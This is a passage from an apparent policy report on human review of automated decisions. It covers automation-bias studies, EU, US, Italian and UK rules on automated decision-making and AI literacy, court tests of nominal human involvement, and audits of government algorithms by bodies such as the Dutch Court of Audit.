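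Knowing the subject seems to protect people more than a short course on AI does, but the protection is far from complete. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), trained tutors erred in 66% of cases where an AI label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for lay participants. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

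### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

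Doctors who received correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points.

The trial shows that people remain vulnerable to wrong advice even after a course far longer than most office training. It does not measure how much the training helped, because every doctor had received it. Untrained doctors might have done even worse.

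A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, changed what doctors saw on screen instead. It gave 72 doctors trained in AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement is encouraging, but the traffic light is another automated recommendation. If all the models share a mistake, the light may be green and give the doctor another reason to accept the error.

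### What Article 4 of the AI Act requires

The original Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI literate. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened that duty. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. They must consider these people's knowledge, experience and training, the context in which they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it. Under the article, organisations need not guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual. The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened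 smaller firms in particular.

The article sets no syllabus, number of hours, test or certificate. It requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European AI Board to adopt recommendations that include common objectives. These will largely determine what regulators accept. Going by the wording alone, an organisation should be able to show what it did and why that suited its staff and systems, which would be hard if it gave programmers and benefit caseworkers identical slides.

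The change is partly reasonable, because no employer can guarantee that everyone on a course will learn enough. But a deployer can now comply even if its reviewers miss most of the errors planted to test them. The duty also does not require deployers to educate applicants, and it may not cover staff who use fixed-rule systems, because these can fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

### Does training shift the blame to staff?

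Critics can argue that training lets an organisation blame its staff for faults of design or workload. If a caseworker has signed a form confirming that she understands automation bias, her managers can treat the next wrong refusal as her failure. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how accounts of individual blunders hide the conditions behind them. Nurses and pilots work at the "sharp end", while administrators, regulators and technology suppliers at the "blunt end" control their resources and constraints. *Humans and Automation* uses "abuse" to mean automating work without due regard for the effect on human performance. This tends to leave people with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

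The argument is convincing where staff could not have acted on their training. Training cannot enable a reviewer to find a missing payslip in 72 seconds. HMRC could have taught its officers about gaps in the travel records, but HMRC itself left the payroll check out of their process.

Holding people responsible does not reliably make them more careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline pilots in a simulator that they would be accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so the finding does not show that an employer can create the feeling.

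Training matters because every other control needs competent people. Someone has to choose the groups for a disparity test, recognise that a drift alarm matters and ask the vendor difficult questions. This applies at least as much to developers, managers and boards as to caseworkers, and it does not justify holding caseworkers responsible for conditions they cannot change.

An organisation can test whether its reviewers miss errors because of their training or their working conditions. It can give trained reviewers cases with planted errors, ample time and all the documents, and put similar errors in their normal queue. If they catch 80% in the first setting and 30% in the second, the main problem is the workload or the review screen. If they catch 30% in both, they need better training, or no reviewer could detect the errors from the file.

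### Losing the ability to decide unaided

People who rarely make decisions without a system may become worse at judging its output. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that participants readily used AI help to detect misinformation but did not learn to detect it themselves. AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* gives figures for what appears to be the same study, which followed 67 people for four weeks. Participants were 21% more likely to judge an item correctly with AI, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new items had fallen by 15.3%.

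Judging headlines is very different from deciding claims, but there is some evidence from professional work. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* cites a study in which doctors who had used AI to detect cancer became worse at detecting it alone. New staff may never acquire the skill in the first place. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes fears that trainees who treat a chatbot as an answer engine will not learn to form their own diagnoses, though these fears rest partly on opinion pieces and surveys.

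An agency can maintain its staff's ability to decide cases unaided by having them decide some before they see the system's output. If 40 caseworkers each decide two such cases a week, at half an hour per case, this takes 40 hours a week, or about one full-time post. The studies don't establish how much practice is enough, so the agency should track accuracy on these cases. It should include new recruits and have an experienced colleague give them feedback, since they may otherwise repeat mistakes without learning from them. These staff will have to decide every claim by hand if the agency ever suspends the system.

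## Legal duties and the rights of people affected

An organisation cannot lawfully set aside a legal duty, as it can a training course or a validator's decision. The law bans some uses of decision systems, such as inferring an employee's race or religion from data about them. It requires other controls, including impact assessments, trained reviewers and, under Article 4 of the AI Act, measures to support staff's AI literacy. It also gives individuals rights to information, correction and review, which can expose errors the organisation has missed. An organisation that fails to comply can be fined, have to pay damages or have the decision overturned.

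Each rule applies only to decisions that meet certain factual conditions. A generous right is of little use if the organisation can easily arrange its work to avoid meeting them.

### GDPR Article 22, step by step

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article applies to fixed rules as well as machine learning, so it covers some systems outside the AI Act's definition of AI.

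The regulation restricts automated decisions that affect people seriously enough, and its preamble gives the refusal of an online loan application as an example. If a bank's software refuses an application and no person took a real part in the decision, the bank needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the applicant has given explicit consent.

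A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must also let the applicant request human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the software uses sensitive data, such as health records.

Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Article 35 requires an impact assessment when an organisation systematically evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results. Article 35 does not contain the word "solely", so adding a human reviewer does not remove the duty to assess.

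### When a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, sells credit scores to banks. After a bank refused an applicant a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court wanted to close a gap in protection, because on SCHUFA's reading SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no explanation and the bank would have owed her one that only SCHUFA could give. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition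 that applies even if nobody invokes it.

The judgment does not define "strongly". One way to measure the score's influence would be to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off, who should otherwise be similar. If the bank refuses 10% of those who score 601 and 90% of those who score 599, the score determines the outcome in most of these cases, no matter who formally makes the decision.

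### What an explanation must contain

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

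The Court suggested that it might be enough to show how different data would have changed the result. A credit company could write, for example, that the applicant would have passed with one missed payment instead of three. If she has missed only one, she knows what to challenge. The explanation must describe what the system actually did, so software that only estimates how a complex model reached its result may not satisfy the judgment.

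Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which balances the two sides' interests and decides what can stay secret. The applicant may therefore have to bring a case to get the explanation, which few people would do over a phone contract.

### Proposals to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban on automated decisions and make such decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made a similar objection.

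Member state governments in the Council have changed the text several times. An early compromise appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The May version kept much of the Commission's rewrite but restored the "right not to be subject" wording, as Barczentewicz (2026) explains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*.

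The Commission had also wanted to state that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even when a person could have made it. In the May version this appears only in a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage. That version also calls for the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, to set criteria for decisions under Article 22. Barczentewicz, whose institute favours lighter rules, complains that this leaves the hard questions to guidance that courts will generally not review.

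The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The May wording on Article 22 may not be final, since the Council has changed its mind on other parts of the package. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the October text contains an article on using personal data for AI, which the May version had reduced to a recital. Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, so Article 22 remains in force unchanged.

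### Articles 14, 26 and 27 of the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties depend on the type of system, so an organisation cannot avoid them by adding a reviewer. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, managing workers, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits.

Article 14 mainly addresses the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system.

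Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system at work, and deployers must generally tell people when one helps make decisions about them.

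Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must identify who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the regulator. A private employer that screens job applicants generally has no such duty, although the Act classifies hiring as a high-risk use.

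These articles require conditions for good review, but they set no minimum time per case and do not expressly require anyone to count the errors that overseers catch. Even if a provider installed an override button and a deployer trained its staff, the staff might still have only 72 seconds for each file.

The EU has also delayed these duties. Under the AI part of the Omnibus, which the EU adopted in June 2026, the duties for the listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the delay to standards, guidance and national authorities not being ready on time. Until the duties apply, a European who loses a benefit or a job because of a score must rely mainly on the GDPR, national law and any rights under discrimination or employment law.

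The GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, which disparity tests often need. Barczentewicz reports that a new Article 4a lets deployers, as well as providers, use such data to detect bias if this is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place.

### Newer rules in the United States, Italy and Britain

The newer laws differ mostly in how much influence a system must have before they apply.

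| Law and start date | Trigger | Main duty | What the person gets | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 947, July 2027 | System is the sole or primary basis for discipline or dismissal | No sole reliance; a person must corroborate | Notice and a description of their own data | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
| California privacy rules, January 2027 | System replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Notice before use | Opt-out, with limits for employment | Privacy agency and attorney general |
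| Colorado SB 26-189, January 2027 | Output materially influences a major decision | Notice before the decision and after a bad outcome | Correction of data and human review | Attorney general |
| Connecticut's 2026 act, October 2027 for notices | Output is a substantial factor in an employment decision | Notice | Information about the system's use | Attorney general |
| Italy's Decree 179, October 2026 | Employer uses AI for a final employment decision | An effective and independent human decision | Explanation; a decision in breach is void | Courts |
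| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Safeguards for the person affected | Human review and a chance to contest | Information Commissioner and courts |

California's governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025 and signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bans employers from relying solely on a system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on a system must have a person corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if that person cannot corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The act does not cover hiring or pay. A union agreement can waive the act if it does so explicitly and protects workers against algorithmic management.

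A serious weakness of the corroboration rule is that the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. If software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because a faulty scanner missed half her parcels, a manager who checks the scanner record will find that it supports the recommendation. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, required an "independent investigation", which might have led the manager to check the parcels or ask the worker.

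Colorado's law applies to more kinds of decision, including housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a deployer must tell people before it uses a covered system, which it can do with a prominent public notice. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask which kinds of data the system used, correct factual errors and request human review.

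Several exceptions narrow these rights. The deployer must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and people cannot demand correction of a score or prediction. The act also excludes activities related to fraud prevention technology. A benefit agency with a model like DWP's could therefore argue that the act gives claimants no right to notice or review when the model delays their payments.

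Connecticut's law covers only employment decisions. LexBlog explains that a system's output is a "substantial factor" if it meaningfully alters the outcome. The duty to notify employees and applicants begins on 1 October 2027, according to Proskauer. Ogletree reports that employers cannot use reliance on AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* also lists correction rights and a human appeal, but Ogletree and Proskauer concentrate on notices.

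Italy's Legislative Decree 179 has been in force since 23 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026), the decree prohibits basing final decisions on hiring, discipline, appraisal, dismissal and changes to a job solely on automated processing. Employees cannot waive this protection, even by consent. They can ask for an explanation of the reasons for a decision, how far the AI contributed to it and the main parameters.

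The decree's human-decision rule does not apply to recruitment and candidate selection, even when the outcome is a rejection. An employer could therefore reject 950 of 1,000 applicants automatically and still comply with the decree, as long as a person makes the final choice among the other 50. Article 22 still applies to those 950 rejections, because a national decree cannot remove a protection in an EU regulation.

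By contrast, Britain's 2025 act allows fully automated decisions in more circumstances than before, except where they use sensitive data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has tried to limit the risks through guidance. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) reports that the ICO expects employers to carry out impact assessments, review their systems for bias every month and tell candidates how to challenge a decision. In its draft guidance, the ICO also urges caution about letting a tool make the final decision instead of just analysing candidates' data.

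### How a nominal reviewer can avoid the trigger

Organisations can try to avoid laws that apply only to solely automated decisions by adding a nominal human step. A bank that refuses applicants automatically owes them the protections of Article 22 of the GDPR. If it pays someone to click "confirm" 400 times a day, it can claim that a person made each decision. The applicants are then worse off, because the same software decides but the bank says they have no right to contest the result under that article.

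Under European guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But an applicant who receives a signed refusal cannot tell whether anyone read the file.

SB 947 is meant to solve this by also covering "primary" reliance, but it does not define the term. According to a National Law Review article on the act, this gap is likely to lead to litigation. Suppose software flags 40 of a company's 2,000 workers as unproductive, and a manager reads those 40 files and dismisses 30 people. She can say she relied on the files. But she never looked at the other 1,960, some of whom may have had worse records, so without the software most of the 30 would probably still have their jobs.

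The employer must corroborate each dismissal and send notices if "primarily" means that the outcome would have been different without the output. It may avoid these duties if the word means that the output carried more weight with the manager than anything else. The first reading fits the purpose of the act better, though it is unclear whether courts will adopt it.

The burden of proof helps workers only after someone has started a case. Once there is proof that a system was used in the decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. However, the employer has to send a notice only if it relied primarily on the system, and it initially makes that judgement itself. A worker who receives no notice may never suspect that software was involved.

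California's privacy rules do not cover systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review, according to ZwillGen. This exclusion usefully rewards businesses that employ real reviewers, but the people those reviewers judge lose the notice that would help them find errors in their data.

Colorado has no such general exclusion. A system's output counts if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. In the warehouse example, the flags would almost certainly count. ZwillGen thinks that if a reviewer examines every case and its inputs and judges it independently, a business might still argue that the output has no material influence. The business would need good evidence, such as logs showing that reviewers often depart from the output and are usually right when they do.

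If nearly every decision involves some scoring, a low trigger will produce so many notices that most people stop reading them. That is still a smaller problem than a trigger the deployer can avoid by adding a clerk to the process, because the few people who do read the notice can act on it.

### How courts test human involvement

The best-known test of nominal review is a court case in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Drivers sued Uber after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's software had detected suspicious patterns, and the company said a specialist team had then investigated them. Uber's procedure required two employees to agree before deactivating a driver's account.

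The Amsterdam District Court accepted this account in March 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated. In April 2023 the Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that the human intervention was little more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deciding. Uber maintained that people had properly reviewed the cases and said the judgments concerned only a few drivers in specific circumstances.

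The two courts considered much the same procedure, but the District Court accepted a description of it, whereas the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the reviewers could have reached a different conclusion. A second reviewer adds little if both see the same fraud alert and neither hears the driver's explanation. An employer that wants to pass the stricter test should record what its reviewers examined, what the worker said in response, and how often reviewers clear people the system flags.

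In 2019, in litigation over an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, held that the decision must include a human contribution able to check, validate or refute the automated result. Zappalà (2026) repeats this test in a discussion of employers' duties in *Sorveglianza umana e diligenza nel controllo dell'algoritmo*. To refute a result, a person needs evidence and authority as well as permission to disagree.

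Colorado's statute sets a similar test. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and have enough information to understand what the output is for and which factors produced it. The reviewer must also not "default to the system output". Under California's privacy rules, the test is similarly whether the person can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

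Colorado's reference to primary evidence is probably the most useful part of these tests, because it would require a manager to look at the parcels or interview a witness, not just reread the score. The ban on defaulting is harder to enforce, because a low override rate does not prove carelessness and none of these tests requires planted errors.

Gig workers would benefit most from such tests, because platforms often manage them through software. Yet SB 947 leaves them out, according to a second National Law Review article, which argues for stronger enforcement. An earlier version of the bill covered "deactivation", the platforms' word for dismissal. The word is no longer in the main duties of the final text, though it still appears once in the section on the burden of proof.

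### What a breach costs

An organisation that breaks Article 22 can face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also claim compensation for financial or emotional harm. California's civil penalty under SB 947 is $500 per violation.

If corroborating a dismissal properly takes two hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, skipping the work saves $120. A $500 penalty outweighs that saving only if the chance of having to pay it is above 24% (120/500). The employer may risk more than $500, because one dismissal could involve several violations and a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees in a civil action. Workers cannot sue under the act in their own name. They may be able to use another California law to seek penalties on the state's behalf, but according to the article arguing for stronger enforcement, they could not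 recover lost wages or damages for distress that way.

Colorado and Connecticut leave enforcement to their attorneys general and give businesses 60 days to fix a violation. In Colorado, the attorney general does not have to offer this period to knowing or repeat violators, and the provision expires in 2030. A grace period makes more sense for a missing web page than for a refused mortgage, because the applicant can lose the house to another buyer while the business takes its 60 days to correct its notices.

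Colorado also gave its Department of Law $46,190 for the act's first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department may use existing staff too, but two days a week is very little for a law that covers seven sectors.

Italy's remedy is much closer to what a dismissed worker needs. If a dismissal is void, the job has not legally ended. An employer that loses after ten months could owe a worker on €2,000 a month about €20,000, and might have to take her back. That gives employers a strong reason to keep evidence of a real human decision. The remedy still depends on the worker bringing a claim, and it does not help a candidate whom software rejected at an early stage.

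### Would stricter duties improve decisions?

Colorado has retreated from stricter duties. Its 2024 AI law would have imposed duties of care and required risk assessments, but SB 26-189 replaced that law before it took effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Business groups criticised the scope of these duties, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared companies would avoid the state. Because the law never applied, nobody learned whether those fears were justified or whether the assessments would have prevented wrong decisions.

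The objection to paperwork is reasonable, given how many entries in Canada's register do not mention uncertainty. Small organisations also pay relatively more, because the cost of writing an assessment does not fall in proportion to the number of people affected.

There is some evidence that organisations do too little when left to themselves. The ICO spoke to a selection of employers about automated recruitment and found that they needed to be more transparent, involve humans more consistently and monitor better for bias. The findings cover the employers' practices, not how many candidates they wrongly rejected.

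Giving people a right to request a review may correct more errors per hour of staff time than requiring a review of every decision. Suppose an organisation refuses 10,000 people a year and 200 of the refusals are wrong. If the law requires a six-minute review of every refusal, and reviewers find 30% of the errors, they spend 1,000 hours correcting 60 decisions, or about 17 hours per correction. Suppose instead that people can request a 30-minute review, and that 500 do, including 80 of the 200 who were wrongly refused. If the reviewers, who now have the applicants' own evidence, correct 70% of those 80 errors, they spend 250 hours correcting 56 decisions, or about four and a half hours per correction.

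Review on request is much cheaper in this example, but 120 wrongly refused people never ask for it. It also works only if the refusal letter gives specific reasons. If a vague letter meant that only 20 of the 200 asked, reviewers would correct 14 decisions. A right to request review therefore needs a duty to explain, like the one the Court of Justice set out in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The organisation should also review a random sample of refusals for groups who seldom complain, such as people who cannot read the language of the letter.

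The case for stricter remedies and explanations is therefore stronger than the case for longer assessments. Giving specific reasons costs little once an organisation has built a system that can produce them, and it lets people supply facts the organisation lacks. An employer pays compensation for lost wages only if it breaks the law and someone loses pay. A legislature could also require deployers to test their reviewers with planted errors and report the results to the regulator. Deployers would then find it much harder to present a clerk who clicks "confirm" as a human decision-maker.

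From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the office has brought, how many grace periods businesses have received and how many they have missed. But the law does not require anyone to count how many wrong decisions businesses reverse.

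## Independent bodies that inspect and correct

Few organisations voluntarily count their own wrong decisions. Inspectors who do not answer to the managers running a system have less reason to avoid counting them. These inspectors range from internal auditors to national regulators, and they differ greatly in what they can see and what they can change.

### Four tests of a real check

An inspecting body needs independence, which depends on who appoints its members, who can dismiss them and who sets its budget. It needs access to the data, code, logs and staff, without the project team choosing what it sees. Its members need enough expertise to know what to look for. It needs the power to compel changes, either directly or through someone who will act on its findings.

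Suppose an agency's model wrongly flags many disabled claimants. If the model's sponsor controls the auditors' budget, the auditors may decide to examine something else. Without the case files, they can't confirm the problem, and if they know little about disability benefits, they may never think to compare disabled claimants with other claimants. If they have no power to require changes, the agency can carry on as before even after they prove the fault.

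The table applies the tests to typical arrangements. National law or a contract can make any of these bodies stronger or weaker.

| Body | Independence | Access | Expertise | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Partial; same employer | Usually wide | Strong on procedures, often weaker on models | Reports to the board |
| Ethics committee | Weak if managers pick the members | What the project team presents | Varies | Usually advice only |
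| Works council or union | Strong; staff choose it | What law or agreement grants | Often needs an outside expert | Bargaining, sometimes a veto |
| Outside auditor | Partial; the client pays | What the contract grants | Can be high | Usually none |
| State audit office | Strong | Wide legal powers | Strong on finance and IT | Reports to parliament |
| Ombudsman | Strong | Files behind a complaint | Strong on casework | Recommendations |
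| Regulator | Fairly strong; government often sets the budget | Legal power to demand information | Varies | Orders and fines |

Ethics committees are usually the weakest of these bodies, but a company can strengthen its committee at little expense. It could refuse to launch any high-risk system without the committee's approval, and require the board to publish its reasons whenever it overrules the committee.

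Ombudsmen have a different weakness, because they mostly learn of errors from complaints, and people cannot complain about errors they do not know about. Dutch justice officials have registered some criminal cases under the wrong person's name. According to *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, by the Algemene Rekenkamer (the national audit office), the innocent person gets no message when a criminal record appears. Many find out only when they fail to get a certificate of good conduct or have trouble travelling.

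Regulators have the most power, but a ruling against one organisation may do little to change others. The Dutch data protection authority found the tax office's approach to identifying potential fraudsters unlawful and discriminatory. Yet it warned in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since a parliamentary inquiry into the childcare benefits scandal (Dutch News, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024). Justice inspectors later found faults in the tools the probation service used to judge whether offenders were likely to reoffend (Dutch News, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026).

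### Worker representatives

Works councils and unions are fairly independent of the employer because staff choose their own representatives. However, they often lack technical knowledge, and the employer holds the data. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, addresses both problems. Platforms must consult representatives and give them detailed written information about the systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them. Larger platforms must also pay for an expert to help the representatives. Individual workers can ask for an explanation of a significant decision and have a person review it.

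Representatives can also combine cases. One driver who loses his account cannot show that the software treats part-time drivers more harshly, but a union with 300 similar complaints might. The directive makes this easier because it requires platforms to let workers contact one another and their representatives, and bars the platforms from reading the messages.

A platform that has to consult workers' representatives can still go ahead over their objections. A works council has much more power where national law requires its agreement before an employer introduces monitoring software. It could withhold agreement until the employer promises, for example, monthly figures on warnings and dismissals, broken down by age. But representatives act for the workforce, so job applicants and customers can't rely on them.

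### Outside auditors and New York's hiring law

The organisation under inspection usually chooses and pays the outside auditor and decides whether to hire it again, so an auditor that wants more work has a reason to be lenient.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity, much like the adverse impact ratio described earlier. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help a candidate who sues for discrimination. The required tests do not cover age or disability, so software that rejects nearly everyone over 50 could still produce perfect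 ratios.

The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces the employer's discretion, and the employer is the first to judge whether it does. Suppose 50 of 1,000 employers publish an audit. The other 950 may have no covered tool, may have misjudged the one they have, or may be ignoring the law. A candidate cannot tell from an employer's website which of these is true. Rejected candidates seldom know enough to complain, so the city can find out only by inspecting the employers' systems.

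### How an audit proceeds

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji and colleagues set out a procedure for companies that audit their own systems. Auditors must produce documents at each of five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

Auditors of a benefit agency's fraud model would start with scoping, where they settle what the model is for, whom it could harm and which standards it must meet. In the mapping stage, they would trace who built the model, who uses it and where claimants' evidence enters the process. They would then collect artifacts such as descriptions of the training data, earlier test results and the vendor's contract. During testing, they would try to make the system fail, for instance by entering claims whose correct outcome they already know. In the reflection stage, they would compare the results with the standards and decide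 what the agency must repair.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an imaginary software consultancy that has adopted five principles, including fairness and privacy, and audits two hypothetical client projects. The example makes the stages easier to follow but is not evidence that such audits find faults in real systems.

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) had to write its own standards before auditing government algorithms, because the Dutch government had no framework of basic requirements for them. It developed one in 2021 in consultation with many government organisations, and used it to examine governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, IT management and ethics.

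Many audits fail at follow-up. The Dutch justice ministry hires ethical hackers to test its security, but the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch court of audit, reports that the tests keep finding the same three main weaknesses: poor network monitoring, unsafe access management and unsafe network design. The Court can press for repairs through its annual audits. In its *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of answers to a parliamentary committee, it promised to check in the next audit whether the minister's measures on IT problems had worked. An internal auditor could also press for repairs by recording who must fix each fault, by when, and what evidence will prove the repair.

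### The Dutch test of nine algorithms

The best-known results come from the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The Court chose nine algorithms in use, each from a different organisation, selecting for variety, high risk and a large effect on people and businesses. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

Three of the nine government algorithms that the Netherlands Court of Audit examined met its basic requirements, according to *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). They were used to assess whether people were medically fit to drive, match traffic fines to number plates, and check whether benefit payments were in order. The medical system partly automates a decision that can lead to someone losing their driving licence, so even a system with serious effects could meet the requirements.

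Many of the faults were basic. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check for bias in a system that forecasts where and when crime is likely. The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office could not independently verify that its software judged the quality of passport photographs correctly, so it might not have noticed if the software rejected more photographs of people with dark skin.

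The Court chose algorithms partly for their risk, so these results do not mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms are faulty. It tested whether organisations had their risks under control, which is easier to establish than how many drivers the medical system wrongly judged unfit. A pass therefore does not prove that an algorithm makes few mistakes.

The state secretary for digitisation responded quickly to the audit and promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. But the Netherlands Court of Audit called the reactions of the police and the migration service particularly worrying, and said the responsible minister should ask both to deal with the risks. The Court could publish its criticism but had to leave correction to ministers and parliament.

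### Later audits of Customs and the police

Two audits from May 2026 show how organisations can monitor a system's activity without learning whether it works. Dutch Customs selects shipments for inspection using thousands of risk profiles, which are fairly simple fixed rules. Hundreds of them are for detecting strategic goods, such as weapons and products with both civilian and military uses. In 2024 Customs carried out 500 more checks on such goods than it had agreed to. But it could not show how effective the profiles were, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026).

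Some of the profiles that the Court examined had produced one hit or none in 2024. A wrong setting caused all but one of another profile's hits, and the remaining hit led to no findings. Customs staff evaluated the profiles mainly by counting hits and checks instead of looking at what inspectors had found. These profiles select goods, but a benefit agency could make the same mistake with people, reporting a record number of fraud investigations without knowing how many uncovered fraud.

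The police audit concerned iTrechter, software that searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for signs of crime. The Algemene Rekenkamer checked 48 risks in how a team that patrols major roads uses the software, and found that the police fully or partly controlled most of them. A public prosecutor must approve each profile in advance, and no profile may run for longer than a year. Officers decide which alerts to follow up, and they may not use police powers on the basis of one alert alone.

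However, the police had not carried out the legally required data protection impact assessment. They also did not record what the alerts led to, so nobody can tell how many alerts officers acted on or how often doing so produced a result. The software was out of date, and the police had been planning to replace it for five years.

In response to follow-up questions from a parliamentary committee, the Algemene Rekenkamer said that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral-looking criterion affects one group more than others. In about half the profiles it examined, the police had not explicitly explained why they needed the personal data. The 2022 audit had already criticised the police for not checking another system for bias. The discovery of a similar gap in iTrechter four years later suggests that organisations may treat an audit finding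 as a fault in one system and not apply it to the rest.

### Public registers

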